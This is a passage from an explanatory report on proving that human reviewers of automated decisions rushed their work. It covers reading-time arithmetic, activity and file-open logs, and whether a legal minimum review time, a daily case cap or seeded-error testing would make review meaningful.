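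Most cases would be harder to prove. Suppose each of the 240 files at the benefits agency contains 600 words and the law requires the reviewer to read every file in full. At the average reading speed, each file takes two and a half minutes, so she could read at most 192 in eight hours. At least 48 files were therefore not read in full, although the total doesn't show which ones.

Her lawyer could reply that she reads 300 words a minute, which is within the normal range. At that speed, eight hours would be just enough time for all 240 files. To answer this, the regulator would need to know that she spent only 300 minutes on review, enough for 150 files. But her software stops counting after five seconds of inactivity and recorded only 80 active minutes, so the case could depend on how the software counts pauses.

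Records of which documents the reviewer opened would often be better evidence than times. For the 200 cases she approved from a list, a log showing that she never opened the files would settle whether she had reviewed them. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers actually considered. The August draft of the rules required "review timestamps", a written justification and a list of the evidence available to the reviewer, which may include evidence the reviewer never opened. It required these records only for reviews that people request, not for the original decisions.

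The burden of proof may matter more than the quality of the review log. Colorado's presumption puts that burden on the organisation, so missing records count against it. If a regulator instead has to prove that reviews were rushed, an organisation is safer with poor records than with good ones.

### Would a legal minimum time help?

The best argument for a minimum review time is that it is easy to understand and check. It would rule out sign-offs that take a second or two, and it would give reviewers like Debby Day at Cigna a legal reason to refuse a faster pace. At two minutes per case, 1,000 cases a day would take more than 33 hours of review, so an organisation would have to hire enough reviewers or accept fewer cases.

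The right minimum review time depends on the task. Fifteen seconds would be enough to check one box but too short to find an error at the end of a letter. If the minimum were three minutes, a reviewer checking one box would waste most of that time.

A legal minimum review time can take time away from hard cases. Suppose a reviewer has five hours for 150 easy cases and 50 hard ones. If she spends 20 seconds on each easy case, she has five minutes for each hard one. If the law requires at least 60 seconds per case, she has three minutes for each hard one.

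Managers could also meet a legal minimum review time by disabling the "approve" button until the time is up. No study described here has tested a legal minimum, so it is unclear how many reviewers would use the wait to read. An organisation might also drop human review where the law allows it. Colorado, for example, permits decisions based solely on software if people receive the required notices.

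A cap on daily cases avoids some of these problems. It guarantees the same average time but lets the reviewer move quickly through easy cases and spend more time on hard ones. She also gains less from rushing. The cap still has to suit the task, and employers may treat it as a target, as many laboratories did with the 100-slide limit.

Neither a minimum nor a cap shows whether reviewers catch errors. A regulator could instead require organisations to test their reviewers with seeded errors and report the catch rate and false overturn rate. The regulator would need to choose or inspect the seeded errors so that organisations couldn't plant easy ones. For organisations with too few cases to measure a catch rate, a cap based on the time floor for their own files is probably more practical.
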